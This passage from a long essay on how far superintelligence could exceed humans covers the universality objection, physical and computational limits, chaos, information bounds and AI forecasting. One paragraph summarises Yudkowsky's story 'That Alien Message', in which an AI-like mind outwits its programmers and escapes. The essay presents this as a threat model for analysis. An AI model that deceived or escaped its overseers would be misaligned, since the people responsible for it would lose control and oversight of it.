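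The two views depend on each other, since culture needs a brain that can imitate and talk. They disagree about what would happen beyond that threshold. Zhu, in *How special are human brains among animal brains?*, asks whether human thought is different in kind from animal thought or mostly a scaled-up version of it. A third possibility is that a small change in the brain made language possible, and language produced the rest of the gap between humans and other animals. If so, evolution could take that step only once, and the gap would be poor evidence for a second jump of similar size, unless some other change could improve thinking as much as language did.

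### What each view implies for machines

If brain design made the difference, a small improvement in an AI's architecture might suddenly make it much more capable. One system could then discover things that a civilisation of less capable minds had missed.

On the culture view, quality matters less and the collective form matters more. Language models learn from an enormous share of what people have written, so they already have much of what separates a modern engineer from a Stone Age hunter. Further progress would depend on new discoveries, many of which need slow experiments. But machines could also be better than people at accumulating culture, since exact copies would keep the skills that Henrich's pupils lose by learning imperfectly.

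The case for very powerful AI doesn't depend on there being thoughts humans cannot reach. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats quality as adding to the gains from speed and copying, and suggests that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. One of its examples is the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. The example supports the conclusion that modest advantages can bring great power, but it also supports the cultural explanation of where such advantages come from.

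### The universality objection

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could have thoughts that are closed to humans. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same.
3. Creating and understanding explanations is a kind of computation.
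4. Therefore people can in principle understand any explanation that another mind can. Where they lack speed or memory, they can build machines to supply it.

Deutsch accepts that an AI could think faster and remember more than humans. In his view, believing in a superiority that humans could not match, however much speed and memory they had, is like believing in the supernatural.

The first two steps are sound mathematics, but they don't account for how long the work would take. An ordinary processor performs about two billion cycles a second. A person working at one step a second would need 228,000 years to reproduce an hour of its work by hand. This is a difference in speed, so it does not support treating quality as a separate form.

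People can hold only a few items in working memory at once. Paper can store far more, but it doesn't let anyone consider them all together. Experts partly escape the limit by grouping details into larger units, as a chess master does with familiar patterns of pieces. But if a system has ten parts and each depends on the other nine, a person has to study it a few parts at a time and may never notice how the whole behaves. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that we have to work out by slow calculation.

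Carrying out a procedure is also different from coming up with it. Someone who had never heard of calculus could find the slope of a curve by following a page of instructions, but that doesn't mean they could have invented calculus. Universality guarantees that a person can follow the steps once they have them, but not that they would ever think of them.

A better method also differs from a faster worker in a way that mathematics can describe. Sorting a list of $n$ items by comparing every item with every other takes about $n^2$ comparisons, while sorting small groups and repeatedly merging them takes about $n \log_2 n$.

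| Items to sort | Simple method | Better method | Speed-up needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times |

For any one list, enough speed makes up for the worse method, so quality reduces to speed on any single task. But no fixed speed-up is enough for every list, because the better method's lead grows as lists get longer. If a superior mind regularly found methods like this that others missed, calling it merely "faster" would be misleading.

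Deutsch could reply that people can learn the better method once someone shows it to them. That seems right, and his conclusion mostly stands. He has a good case that people could understand any explanation that comes in manageable pieces, but they might not find it in a useful amount of time.

On a recent version of the objection, "super-equipped" would be a better term than "superintelligent". The argument is that there are exactly eight ways any system can deal with conflicting demands and limited information. More speed and memory make a system better at using them but can't add a ninth, much as a crane lifts more than a person without doing a new kind of lifting. The term does fit the advantages people most often list, such as faster components and copying. But even if the list of eight is complete, a system could far outperform humans while using the same eight ways, just as a chess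 grandmaster who shares them with a beginner still wins every time.

Part of the same argument is that if a result can't even in principle be explained to people, it isn't intelligence at all. But some results that could be explained in principle are far too long for anyone to follow. In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a computer to prove that nobody can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving the same colour to all three members of some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof took up 200 terabytes and would take about 380,000 years to read at a thousand characters a minute. Each step is simple and a computer can check them all, but no person will ever follow the whole proof. The computer worked through a vast number of cases to produce it, so the proof isn't an example of superior quality.

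Noah Smith's "cloud laws", regularities he thinks may be too diffuse for a person to grasp, would be a more interesting example. If the economy followed such laws, a large model might predict it well without anyone being able to explain why. A person could eventually get the same forecast by doing the model's arithmetic by hand, so the prediction would be open to us in Deutsch's sense, though we might still not understand it. Deutsch could answer that the model doesn't understand the economy either, because a forecast alone doesn't explain why anything happens. Even so, a person trading against the model would be at a disadvantage.

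### A test for quality

The argument about what is possible in principle is hard to settle, but a practical test avoids most of it. One system is better in quality than another at a task if the weaker one could not match it even with as many copies and as much extra time as is practical. By this test, Vinge's fast dog would be lower in quality than a human. What counts as practical depends on the budget, so cheaper computers could change the result. The test also covers only one task at a time.

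Games offer the clearest comparisons. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from four young experts. Each side had a day per move. Kasparov won in 62 moves, so numbers didn't make up for the difference in skill, at least for that crowd organised in that way. But he found the game extremely hard, and few of the voters could have challenged him alone.

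AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games, beat Stockfish, then one of the best conventional chess programs, even when Stockfish had ten times as much time. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Choosing which positions to examine mattered more than examining a thousand times as many. However, the two programs ran on different hardware, and AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position, so the match didn't compare them at equal amounts of computation.

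Another DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, shows how easily extra time can be mistaken for higher quality. It plays Go with a neural network that proposes moves and a search that looks ahead. Playing the network's first choice without any search earned a rating of 3,055, while the full program reached 5,185. With that gap in ratings, the network alone would score on average about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Both used the same network, so the difference came from the time spent looking ahead.

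People can understand at least some superhuman chess play. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess and used them to teach four leading grandmasters. All four did better on similar puzzles afterwards. Four players are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits Deutsch's claim that people can learn ideas they failed to discover.

In mathematics, a comparison by the research institute Epoch AI comes close to the test. In September 2026, Epoch gave several models equal budgets for FrontierMath Erdős. One solved two problems and the others solved none. A difference in quality could produce this result, but so could a moderate difference in luck or skill. Suppose another model had a 10 percent chance of solving each of those two problems within the budget. It would fail at both 81 percent of the time. With fifty times the budget,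 spent on independent attempts, its chance of solving each would be 99.5 percent. If its chance per attempt were 0.1 percent, fifty attempts would raise it to only about 5 percent. Equal budgets can't distinguish these cases well. Doing so would require repeatedly raising the weaker models' budgets to see whether they ever caught up.

OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of 2026 are harder to interpret. Even when a computer has checked a proof in Lean, a person must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the manuscript, and OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version could contain errors. A verified proof shows that the system could find it, but not how many copies of a weaker model it would have taken to find it too. A huge group of agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so any advantage in quality is hard to separate from the advantage in numbers.

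Old problems allow a rough comparison between AI and people. The Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed, was open for 87 years before an AI model disproved it, though only a few mathematicians worked on it at any one time. A single map that meets the conditions and sends two different points to the same place is enough to disprove it. No one who had tried before had found such a map, but people can check with ordinary algebra that the AI's example works.

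### Which parts of thinking could improve

None of these results explains what a better mind would do differently. Sotala tries to explain this using research on human experts. In his account, expertise consists of having learned the right patterns and being able to use them in mental simulations.

He illustrates the first part with a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that he had learned what a kitchen fire is like, and this one didn't match. A machine could learn from far more fires than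 any firefighter will attend, and might pick up warning signs that no human has noticed.

When a situation is unfamiliar, experts imagine how it might develop. Klein found that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One economist combined inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to make a fairly accurate forecast of how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, while less skilled experts named only two of these factors and couldn't simulate anything. Klein suspects that working memory limits the size of these simulations. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so an AI that could build such models for any question that came up might account for interactions that people have to ignore.

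Sotala points out that human working memory may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. If so, improving it would require better software, not just more memory chips.

Attention may be another limit on human thought. Sotala describes a forecaster who had to judge whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He first had to learn whether polonium could survive in a body for years, then consider who might have poisoned Arafat, and then whether somebody could have planted the evidence. A person who pursues one of these questions has to put the others aside and may lose sight of the main one. An AI could investigate them all at once and use what it found on each to help answer the others.

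Sotala also expects machines to learn from fewer examples. Child prodigies reach adult standards with much less practice than adults need, and tend to have exceptional working memories. Chess players improve by guessing each move in a grandmaster's game and studying their mistakes, but they can only keep this up for a limited time. A machine could study everything it observes this way. So far, this is the least successful of his predictions. Language models can now hold whole books in working memory, but they still train on thousands of times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

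Sotala cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 gifted people in the United States to show that greater ability continues to bring greater achievement, at least within the human range. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, about 3 percent of the highest quarter got tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4 percent of the lowest quarter, and 7.5 percent earned patents, compared with 3.8 percent. Universities select for ability, so part of the difference in tenure may reflect who gets hired rather than who does better work. The figures still count against the view that the benefits of intelligence vanish near the top of the human range, as Chollet's upper bound might suggest, but they can't show what happens above it.

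All these mechanisms depend on feedback. Weather forecasters and chess players become expert because they soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers and parole officers often don't improve much with experience, because the feedback is poor or the outcome hardly depends on anything they can observe. Better thinking can sometimes make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists worked out which measurements mattered, and Sotala thinks other fields now considered unpredictable could follow. But even a better learner can't improve its predictions if the available observations contain no usable pattern.

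## What physics, logic, computation and chaos rule out

Some limits, including those that Genewein and colleagues list from physics, logic and the theory of computation, apply to every learner. A limit matters less the further it lies above human ability. Some physical limits are so far above what the brain can reach that they rule out almost nothing anyone would want to do, but chaos already stops people from forecasting next month's weather.

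### Physics

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. That is 2.5 million times as fast as the quickest nerve fibres, so the limit hardly matters for a mind the size of a brain. It matters more for a fast collective spread over a planet. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is a long wait for a fast mind, so the collective would have to work as local groups that think mostly on their own.

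Computation also costs energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases at least this much heat:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at that minimum would be enough for $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. Very roughly, the brain's synapses pass on $10^{14}$ signals a second, so each signal uses 70 million times the minimum for one bit. The gap is smaller if one signal is equivalent to many bits. Engineers could also lower the minimum for a given task by cooling the machine or designing it to erase less. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work without erasing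 anything.

Physics also limits how fast matter can process information and how much it can store. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a mass $m$ can process at most $mc^2/h$ bits a second, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. That is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second per kilogram. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most $2\pi RE/(\hbar c \ln 2)$ bits, where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$.

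| Limit | Most that a system like the brain could reach | Human brain, roughly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 300 million metres a second | 120 metres a second | 2.5 million |
| Landauer (20 watts, 300 kelvin) | $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits erased a second | $10^{14}$ signals a second | 70 million |
| Bremermann (1.4 kilograms) | $2 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second | $10^{14}$ signals a second | $10^{36}$ |
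| Bekenstein (1.4 kilograms, 7 cm radius) | $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ bits stored | $10^{15}$ bits stored | $10^{27}$ |

Nobody expects to build a machine that comes close to Bremermann's limit or the Bekenstein bound. The first treats the machine's entire mass as energy available for computing, and only a black hole stores as much information as the second allows. Practical limits on materials and cooling would stop engineers long before that, but we can't tell from physics where.

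Limits on moving and building things are often much closer to present technology. Genewein and colleagues point out that some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and that making the possible ones takes time and resources. For example, putting one kilogram into low orbit takes at least about 33 megajoules, whatever the design. Present rockets burn fuel containing roughly ten times that energy, so a superintelligent rocket designer could reduce the energy used by a factor of about ten at most. It might reduce the price by far more, since fuel is a small part of a launch's cost.

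### Logic

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms can prove or disprove every statement about the whole numbers, as long as the set covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list its members. A superintelligence could add axioms, but the larger set would leave other statements undecided.

In a related result, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

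Turing's theorem leaves open how many particular programs a given mind could settle. Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a table of rules, give some idea of how far people have got. The more states a machine has, the longer its table. In 2024 an online collaboration that included many amateurs finished working out which machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. Programmers have also designed a machine with 748 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that the machine runs forever. The axioms therefore stop being enough to settle every machine somewhere between 5 and 748 states, and a better mind could presumably settle larger machines in that range than people have.

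Engineers can often avoid the halting problem because they choose which programs to write. A superintelligence that needed reliable software could likewise stick to programs whose behaviour it could prove, but it could not have a perfect method for finding faults in programs written by others.

People can also easily mistake an unsolved problem for an unsolvable one. Until recently, nobody could rule out that the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the AI model Claude had found a proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had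 accepted every step, but they still have to work out how the proof works.

### Problems that take too long

Some problems have answers that a computer could find in principle but not in any reasonable time. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is whether a salesman can visit a list of cities and return home within a given distance. A computer can check a proposed route by adding up its legs, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a route for every list.

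No one has proved whether P equals NP, but most researchers believe they differ. If they do, no mind could find a method that solves every travelling-salesman problem in polynomial time.

Faster hardware helps little with the hardest cases. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no choices. A machine that tries a billion combinations a second can handle 46 choices in about 20 hours. A machine a million times faster can handle only 66 in about the same time, because each extra choice doubles the work and a million is about $2^{20}$. If the work grew as $n^2$ instead, the faster machine could handle a problem a thousand times as large.

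Landauer's minimum shows how quickly such a search outgrows any supply of energy. If each combination requires erasing one bit at room temperature, the Sun's entire output for a year would be enough to try about $4 \times 10^{54}$ combinations, which covers 181 two-way choices. Trying every key of a 256-bit cipher would take more than $10^{22}$ times as much energy. A quantum computer could search $2^n$ combinations in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which doubles the number of choices within reach, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

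These calculations assume that no method is better than trying every combination. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling-salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the best possible. In May 2004 they proved that it was the best. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, far less than checking every route would take.

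Complexity theory usually describes the worst case, but the problems people care about are often much easier. Route-planning algorithms can use the structure of real maps, and a delivery company rarely needs proof that its route is the shortest. In simplified models, finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so the hard cases may be rare in nature.

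Cryptography is different because its designers choose problems they believe to be hard in nearly every case. A superintelligence would probably have to get around a good cipher by stealing the key or finding a mistake in the software. But no one has proved that these ciphers are hard to break, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish it.

### The disputed fall of a hypothesis

Complexity theorists often have to assume limits they can't prove. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that for some constant $c$ above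 zero, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released another. Both describe algorithms that run in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent per variable falls towards zero as $n$ grows, which contradicts the hypothesis, but extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden by the $O$, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.75 for $2^{64}$.

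The proofs are probably right, but their review is not complete. OpenAI published a version in Lean, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the work, though they warned that nobody should take their involvement as certification. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* also reported that independent verification was still to come. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was finished.

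Further support came in November. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an alternative 18-page proof, using ChatGPT extensively but crediting the main ideas to themselves. Other researchers still describe the result differently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Genewein and colleagues call the preprints candidate refutations, which is a reasonable description until the reviewers report.

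Even if the proofs are correct, they don't make any practical problem easier. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the algorithm overtakes the best existing ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, the figure is about $2^{420}$ conditions in a favourable case and $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables for 3-SAT in general. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Claude models, but Tulsyan, in an independent note, agrees with his figure of $2^{33858}$ conditions for the unimproved algorithm in the favourable case.

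The algorithms also don't extend to every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* finds a similar obstacle in problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural translation of an $n$-point network needs about $n \log n$ variables, and the factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the algorithms' savings.

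Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues show that many of those results still hold in a slightly weaker form if theorists instead assume an older conjecture from 1990, which rules out algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ but allows the new ones.

The episode is a reason to distinguish proven limits from assumed ones. Researchers relied on this hypothesis for 27 years, and AI systems seem to have found the flaw within months of becoming good at mathematics. A superintelligence might overturn other assumptions, conceivably including the belief that P and NP differ, but it could not overturn Turing's theorem, which is proven.

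### Chaos

Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that even if this is true, an intelligence that knows the positions only approximately can't calculate the future even approximately when the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error $\delta_0$ becomes $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that a user can tolerate, the forecast is useful until

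$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2/1.5$, or 0.46 per day. A forecast that starts with temperatures wrong by 0.05 degrees then stays within a tolerable error of 5 degrees for ten days. Heninger and Johnson report that real simulations do worse than guessing from the local historical climate after roughly ten days.

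| Improvement in the initial measurements | Days gained |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 |

Each further fifteen days of forecast requires instruments a thousand times better. Even this is too optimistic if the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was right. In 1969 he studied flows that contain motions of many sizes, as the atmosphere does, and found that errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. Better instruments reveal smaller eddies, but the smaller the eddies, the faster errors spread from them to larger ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from motions half their size, and each further halving of size cuts the time by 37 percent. The total is then $5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + \dots$ days, which approaches about 13.5. In such a system, no finite improvement in measurement would extend the forecast beyond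 two weeks.

It is uncertain how closely the real atmosphere follows Lorenz's model. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim found that forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, stayed useful for more than 30 days when they adjusted the starting conditions. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't know. GraphCast also represents small motions poorly, so errors may grow more slowly in its forecasts than in the real atmosphere.

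Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos limits some abilities, however intelligent the forecaster. They accept that a superintelligence could often predict a chaotic system's statistics, as climate scientists can say how much rain a typical April brings without knowing which days will be wet. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or tiny differences at the start determine which of several patterns the system settles into.

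They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. Experiments show that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it matters a great deal, a whole brain emulation, Bostrom's favourite example of a speed superintelligence, might have to simulate proteins or even atoms, because no simpler model of a neuron would be accurate enough. But an emulation would only need to think as well as a person does, not predict what its original would do, so a neuron model with the right statistics may be enough.

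A more general reply to the argument from chaos is that controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. Someone who can act on the system repeatedly needs a forecast only until the next correction. After twenty doublings an error is about a million times its original size, but a controller that measures and corrects the system at every doubling faces an error only twice the original size. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle with tiny, well-timed pushes. Such small pushes work because the system is highly sensitive to small changes, which is also why it is hard to forecast. NASA had already used this sensitivity in the 1980s to send an old satellite to a comet with small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon.

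People can also redesign a system or avoid depending on it. A farmer who grows tomatoes in a heated greenhouse doesn't need to know about frost three weeks ahead.

The reply works best for systems small enough to measure and push everywhere. It doesn't help much with the weather over a continent, where storms carry enormous energy and new errors appear in every cubic metre of air. It doesn't help at all with a single decision that has to be made now and can't be corrected later, such as when to launch an invasion.

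### How much a few observations can reveal

Information theory limits what anyone can learn from data. An observation with two possible results provides at most one bit, so reliably picking out one of $2^k$ equally likely hypotheses takes at least $k$ such observations. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one object among about a million, and 33 are enough to identify any person on Earth, but no intelligence can do either reliably with fewer.

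Noise increases the number of observations needed to tell hypotheses apart. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time. Each flip provides on average only about 0.0003 bits of information about which it is, so even an ideal reasoner needs around 15,000 flips to reach odds of twenty to one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people fall far short of what such bounds allow. In his story, people live in a simulated universe and receive a message from outside it through flashing stars. The senders live so much more slowly that people have ages to study each piece. From very little data, the people work out the physics of the senders' world, and they eventually outwit the senders and escape. The people represent an AI, and the senders represent its programmers. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would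 be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

Three frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits before compression, far more than a statement of the laws of physics needs, so the amount of data doesn't rule this out. But most of those bits describe the apple's colour, the grass and the light. The frames give only three heights for the apple, and constant acceleration fits any three heights, so the observer would need a fourth frame even to test whether the acceleration was constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, while a webcam can measure the apple's position to perhaps one part in 500. The observer therefore couldn't use the frames to choose Einstein's theory over Newton's. At most, the observer might think of Einstein's theory because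 of its mathematical elegance, which fits Yudkowsky's cautious wording.

An intelligence could also have enough information to determine an answer and still be unable to work it out. If a spy knows what the first 48 characters of an encrypted message say, that almost certainly determines the 256-bit key, but finding the key could still require the impossible search described above. Even AIXI, the ideal agent that makes the best use of data, is incomputable.

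A more basic objection is that the necessary observations may not exist yet, as they didn't for relativity in Archimedes' time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. If both make everything observed so far equally probable, the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks. Thinking about a falling apple could not have revealed that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein could test his theory against that figure because astronomers had tracked the planet for centuries.

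How much this objection limits a superintelligence depends on how much existing data people have failed to use. Galileo drew Neptune in his notebooks in 1612 and 1613 but took it for a star, and astronomers didn't discover the planet until 1846. A better mind with Galileo's notes might have suspected it was a planet two centuries earlier. Modern archives are far larger and probably contain many such oversights, but we can't count them until someone finds them.

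### From general limits to particular feats

These limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it could cure ageing, simulate a brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Fully restoring biodiversity may be impossible, because if a species died out and left no usable DNA, the information needed to recreate it is probably gone. A superintelligence could then at best design something similar. This limit doesn't rule out recreating species whose DNA survives.

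Ageing is an example of a problem that the general limits don't settle. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't make ageing inevitable, because a body takes in energy and can use it for repairs, and bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. Complexity theory doesn't rule out a treatment by itself, since the treatment has to work only in human bodies, not in every system that a mathematician could describe. Even if the body is chaotic in some respects, doctors would only have to keep it within a healthy range. But none of this shows that a cure exists, or how many experiments it would take to find one. That depends on how cells and organs fail and whether medicine can repair them safely, which the general limits don't cover.

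## Forecasting and persuasion: are humans already near the ceiling?

Physics and mathematics allow performance well above the human level at most tasks, but chance may leave little room for improvement at some. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect few important tasks to turn out like chess, where computers far outperform people. They think skilled people already do about as well as anything could at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since compared AI with expert humans at forecasting and at milder kinds of persuasion.

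### Two predictions

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage over humans in chess to speed. They argue that in many other areas, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, so nobody could remove it. They call this *irreducible error* and think human performance is "essentially near that limit".

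They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They have in mind "particularly teams of humans", especially those with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They stress self-interest because listeners had little to lose in many tests of persuasion. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

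Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully", and they say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.) To refute the forecasting prediction, an AI should have to beat a team of trained forecasters on new political questions, season after season, by more than the team could gain just by fixing its calibration. To refute the persuasion prediction, it should have to get people to make a real sacrifice, not just change their opinions, much more often than skilled human persuaders can.

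### How chance limits a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Suppose that everything anyone can find out about an election gives the leading candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. The term $p(1-p)$ is then 0.21, whatever the forecaster says. A forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50 or 90 percent has 0.25, and a forecast of 100 percent has 0.30. No forecaster, however intelligent, can have an expected score below 0.21.

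But this minimum depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose that local results, available only in Amharic documents, would raise the leader's chance to 95 percent in half of such elections and lower it to 45 percent in the other half. Someone who reads them can expect a score of about 0.15. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that its agent interpreted election results in Amharic for a forecasting contest. He thinks a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A forecaster who can read a hundred times as much before the deadline has more information, and so a lower minimum. Speed therefore helps in forecasting, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as irrelevant to most tasks because few need fast reactions.

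Nobody can observe the true 70 percent, so nobody knows how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. Good calibration doesn't settle the question, because a forecaster who gave every leader in the example 70 percent would be perfectly calibrated yet score worse than the one who had read the documents. Much of ordinary forecasters' error has, however, turned out to be reducible. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

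*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people often mistake a human limit for an irreducible one. Its main example is predicting protein structure, where human methods levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90. The example shows that a human plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling, but not that election forecasts can improve as much. A protein's shape depends mostly on its sequence, which scientists already have, while an election may depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as a scandal.

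### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions* from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty.

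In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI in late 2025. The best AI had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year, so the gap equaled roughly a year of progress. They extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

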